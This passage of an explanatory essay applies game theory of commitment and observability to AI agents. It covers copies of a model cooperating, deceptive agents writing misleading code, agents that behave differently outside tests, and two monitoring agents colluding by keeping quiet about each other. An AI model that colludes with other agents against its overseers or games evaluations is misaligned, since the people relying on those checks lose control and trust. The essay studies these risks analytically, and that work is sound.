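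A regulator or platform can also make a small agent matter, because it sets one rule for everyone. If a platform bans a tool after the first abuse, any one of a thousand agents can cause all of them to lose it. The platform might also ban the tool in advance because it expects some agent to abuse it. All thousand agents together could then prevent the ban by promising not to abuse the tool, but one agent alone couldn't.

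The last exception matters most for AI. Suppose the same model runs all 100 sellers, and each copy reasons that the others will decide as it does. Each copy then expects to gain 5 by giving up cheating, instead of losing 0.94. This reasoning is disputed. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) notes that the main theories of rational choice disagree about exactly when an agent should cooperate with its copies.

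Perrault and Wilder also warn that copies may cooperate for different reasons. In a recent security incident, OpenAI agents that were largely duplicates of one another appeared to sacrifice their own chances of success to help the group. They might have cared about the group, shared its goals, or found it easy to guess what the others would do. Perrault and Wilder suggest telling these explanations apart by giving the copies conflicting rewards. An agent that cares about the group should keep cooperating, while one that was only pursuing shared goals should stop.

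In the researchers' own simulation, where models complete tasks to pay for their upkeep, different models cooperated for substantively different reasons. Reframing the task could also change their behaviour dramatically. Copies of the same model don't always cooperate, as the bridge experiment with GPT-4o showed.

### How well rivals can see

An option causes harm through lost commitment only if rivals know or suspect that it exists, and giving it up helps only if they can see that it is gone. An agent is therefore worst off when everyone can see that it has the option but nobody could see it give the option up. AI agents may often be in this position, since it is easier to find out what a model can do than to confirm that a particular agent can't do something.

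Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a nearly perfect view of the first move isn't enough to make commitment work. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this claim with a game that shows why. A leading firm chooses its output before a follower does. Payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's listed first.

| | Follower produces little | Follower produces the normal amount |
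|---|---|---|
| **Leader produces a lot** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader produces the normal amount** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's output, the leader produces a lot, the follower produces little, and the leader gets 4.80. If the follower can't see it, the leader does better by producing the normal amount, whatever the follower does. Both then produce that amount, and the leader gets 3.20.

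If the follower gets a report of the leader's output that is wrong 1% of the time, the only equilibrium in which neither firm randomises is for both to produce the normal amount, as if the follower saw nothing. The leader can't always produce a lot in equilibrium, because the follower would expect that, dismiss any report of normal output as an error, and produce little regardless. The leader would then gain by producing the normal amount, which would get it 6.40.

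Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomise. In one such equilibrium of this game, the leader produces a lot 99% of the time. A report of normal output is then as likely to be false as true, and the follower responds by producing the normal amount about half the time, which is just enough to keep the leader from doing so more often.

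Huck and Müller's formulas for this equilibrium imply that the leader gets about 4.78 on average, almost as much as with a perfect view. It still gets 4.60 if 10% of reports are wrong, and its advantage disappears only when more than a quarter are wrong. However, the equilibrium in which both produce the normal amount also exists, so the theory alone doesn't determine which one people will play.

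Huck and Müller had 20 pairs of students play each version for five rounds, with new partners every round. When 1% of reports were wrong, 13 of the 20 leaders produced a lot in the first round and 19 in the last. When 10% were wrong, the number rose from 7 to 14. In an extra ten-round session with the same 10% error rate, 9 of 11 leaders produced a lot in each of the last three rounds.

Leaders kept their advantage because followers didn't reason as Bagwell's equilibrium requires. Followers mostly believed the reports, and the leaders learned to rely on this. Leaders might find it harder to commit when facing an AI follower that reasoned more strictly.

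Other theoretical results suggest that commitment can survive a little noise. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that in almost all games of this kind, with any number of players, at least one equilibrium outcome of the game without noise has a close counterpart when the noise is small. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) finds that a leader keeps an advantage in a noisy market where firms aren't restricted to a few output levels.

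A small cost of observing the leader may undermine commitment more than a small error in what the follower sees. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, show that in many standard games, if the follower must pay even a little to observe the leader, both players get the same payoffs as if the follower could see nothing. A follower that is sure what the leader has done has no reason to pay to check, so the leader expects no check and has no reason to stick to its plan. This is a concern for AI agents because inspecting an agent's code or records takes time and computing power.

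In other situations, a small chance of being seen is enough for cooperation. Halpern and Pass (2018), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, describe two firms that each decide whether to sue the other. Suppose suing gains a firm 1 and being sued costs it 20. If decisions stayed secret, both would sue. But suppose each firm expects the other to sue if it learns of a planned lawsuit and to hold back otherwise. If the chance of a leak is more than 5%, suing costs more than it gains on average, so both hold back.

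### Checking what an AI agent cannot do

An agent can commit only to what others can observe. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) builds this into the definition of an equilibrium by grouping actions that look the same to the other player. A player can commit to one of these groups, but the other player must expect it to choose whatever suits it best within that group. An AI agent that publishes its list of tools therefore commits to that list, but not to any particular way of using the tools.

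A permission is probably the easiest thing to check, because someone other than the agent can enforce it. If a bank refuses payments above $1,000 from an agent's account, a rival can confirm the limit with the bank instead of trusting the agent. But the owner might raise the limit later, so the bank would have to guarantee it for as long as the deal lasts.

A tool's absence is harder to verify. An owner can show a rival the agent's setup, but the agent may be able to write a program that does the tool's job or ask another agent to do it. The owner might also be running a second agent that has the tool.

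A disposition, such as an unwillingness to cheat, is even harder to verify. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* points out that even if an agent never cheats in many tests, it can behave differently on any other input without anyone noticing. Testing deters cheating only if the agent can't distinguish the tests from the real interaction. The paper proves more generally that if both players can always change what they do without changing what the other observes, the information they have about each other creates no new equilibrium outcomes unless they randomise.

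### Agents that can read each other

Reading an agent's code is a more direct way to check its disposition. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which players submit programs, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs that neither player would gain by replacing alone. Suppose each of the two prisoners from the beginning submits this program:

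> If the other program's text is identical to mine, refuse to confess. Otherwise, confess.

The texts match, so both refuse and get 3. A prisoner who submits anything else faces a partner who confesses, and gets at most 2. Both prisoners can still confess, but neither gains by doing so anymore.

This program is fragile, since a single extra space in one copy makes both confess. A more robust program refuses to confess only if it finds a proof that the other program will refuse too. Two such programs both refuse if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each one's refusal depends on the other's. Nobody can exploit this program, because it refuses only after proving that the other will.

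Predictability helps an agent whose code shows that it will repay cooperation and punish cheating, but it can hurt one whose code shows that it will cooperate unconditionally. If a program always refuses to confess, a partner that can read its code can confess safely. Predictability also hurts the seller who would cheat, because buyers no longer have any doubt about it.

Formal proofs about large programs are rarely practical. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes letting language models judge what an opponent's code will do instead. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well models can do this, using 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models predicted whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about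 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced all the meaningful names in the code with random text.

They also had Kimi K2 agents write programs that played against each other. Between rounds, each agent could study its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. Some had instructions to cooperate, some to maximise their own payoff, and some to deceive where that would help. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote code designed to mislead a reader. But they didn't substantially outperform their opponents, and the cooperative agents lost only moderately to them.

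The researchers simulated a population in which successful types become more common, and which type spread depended on the game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperative and deceptive populations were both stable. In a game where taking another player's coin gains 1 and costs the other player 2, purely selfish agents took over. So being able to read code doesn't reliably stop agents from harming others for their own gain. These results come from two-player games and one fairly old model.

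*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces code with short written descriptions of each strategy. One player sees the other's description, then either splits a sum equally or keeps it all, and the two later swap roles. A Claude model reads both descriptions and works out what the deciding player would do. The winner among nine strategies shares with exactly those who would share with it. It scored 59.1, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking.

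In this game, a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one, so a cooperative player loses a lot if others misread it as selfish. Replacing the judge with a different model changed at most 3 of the 81 decisions, which suggests that such misreadings were rare. But the judge always carries out a strategy as written, so no player can describe one strategy and follow another. The tournament therefore shows what agents could gain if their descriptions were binding, but not how to make them binding.

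Agents that learn by trial and error may also need to be readable before they start. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, study two learners that adjust a single number to raise their own payoffs. A learner's chance of cooperating depends on its own number and, less or more strongly, on the other's. Selfish learning leads towards cooperation only if the response to the other's number is strong enough. With the prisoners' payoffs, their formula gives

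(4 + 2 − 3 − 0) / (3 + 4 − 2 − 0) = 0.6

so each learner must respond to the other's number at least 60% as strongly as to its own. This holds when both start out about equally likely to cooperate or defect. In a version where the learners also had to learn how strongly to respond to each other, those that started with no response didn't reliably discover cooperation.

### When cooperation is collusion

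More predictable agents can avoid harming each other, but that may be bad for everyone else. Suppose a company uses two AI agents to check each other's work, and each gains by reporting the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means keeping quiet. The company wants the agents to stay in the equilibrium where both report, even though both would be better off keeping quiet.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* examines how much agents would have to know about each other to escape this problem. It works out how eight simple programs would behave towards each other and checks nearly all of these results by computer. It then gives each program a partial clue about which of the eight it faces. A program cooperates if, given the clue, it is likely enough to be facing one it would cooperate with under full transparency.

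Cooperation appeared suddenly as the clues improved. When programs required 80% confidence, everyone defected in equilibrium if the clues removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. The threshold was 14% when programs required only 50% confidence. When programs required certainty, the clues had to identify the opposing program exactly.

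These clues described how the programs behave. Clues about how similar their code looks worked even better at the 50% level, where removing 7% of the uncertainty was enough. A company might therefore make collusion less likely by hiding which model each agent runs on. But the exact thresholds depend on these eight programs and on an assumption about a few pairs whose behaviour is unproven, so we can't use them to judge how much is safe to reveal to real AI agents.

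### The race to commit first

If agents can bind themselves easily, they may do it too soon. Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *The Commitment Races problem* considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will give in to credible threats. Whoever commits first can therefore dictate terms. For example, if two drivers are heading towards each other, the first to throw out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve.

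To be first here, an agent must bind itself before it learns what the other has done, which gives each agent a dangerous incentive to commit before thinking carefully. In a small game with made-up payoffs, for example, two agents can negotiate an even split, or either can bind itself early to a demand for more.

| | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 commits early |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
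| **Agent 1 commits early** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the only equilibrium where both agents follow the same strategy, each commits early half the time. In a quarter of cases both commit early, their demands clash, and both get nothing. On average each gets 2, less than the 3 they would each get if neither could commit early. But an agent that gave up this ability alone would get only 1, because the other would then always commit early. The ability to commit remedies commitment-driven harm, but here it causes externality-driven harm.

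Kokotajlo mainly worries about commitments that seem reasonable when agents make them. Two AI systems might each commit early on to punishing anyone who bullies them, but define bullying slightly differently. When they meet years later, each sees the other's demands as bullying, and neither can back down.

One objection is that capable agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they would want to think longer, but the advantage of committing first pushes them to stop too soon. Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. But software agents may be able to bind themselves simply by changing their code, and may be harder to retaliate against or care less about their reputations. A third objection is that any agent foolish enough to rush into commitments would be harmless, because it would fall for so many other arguments for acting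 immediately. Kokotajlo hopes so but wouldn't count on it, and isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

Commitments are hard to verify, which also weakens the argument, since a commitment wins nothing if the rival can't see it. An agent could remove the reward for racing to commit by refusing to give in to demands that others commit to early. However, it would have to convince them that it will refuse before they commit, so it would be racing to commit too.

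Conditional programs are a more promising way to avoid a race to commit first. If each program cooperates once it can prove that the other will, it doesn't matter which was written first. The programs still need compatible definitions of cooperation. If each accepts only its own version of a fair split, neither will find a proof that the other will cooperate.
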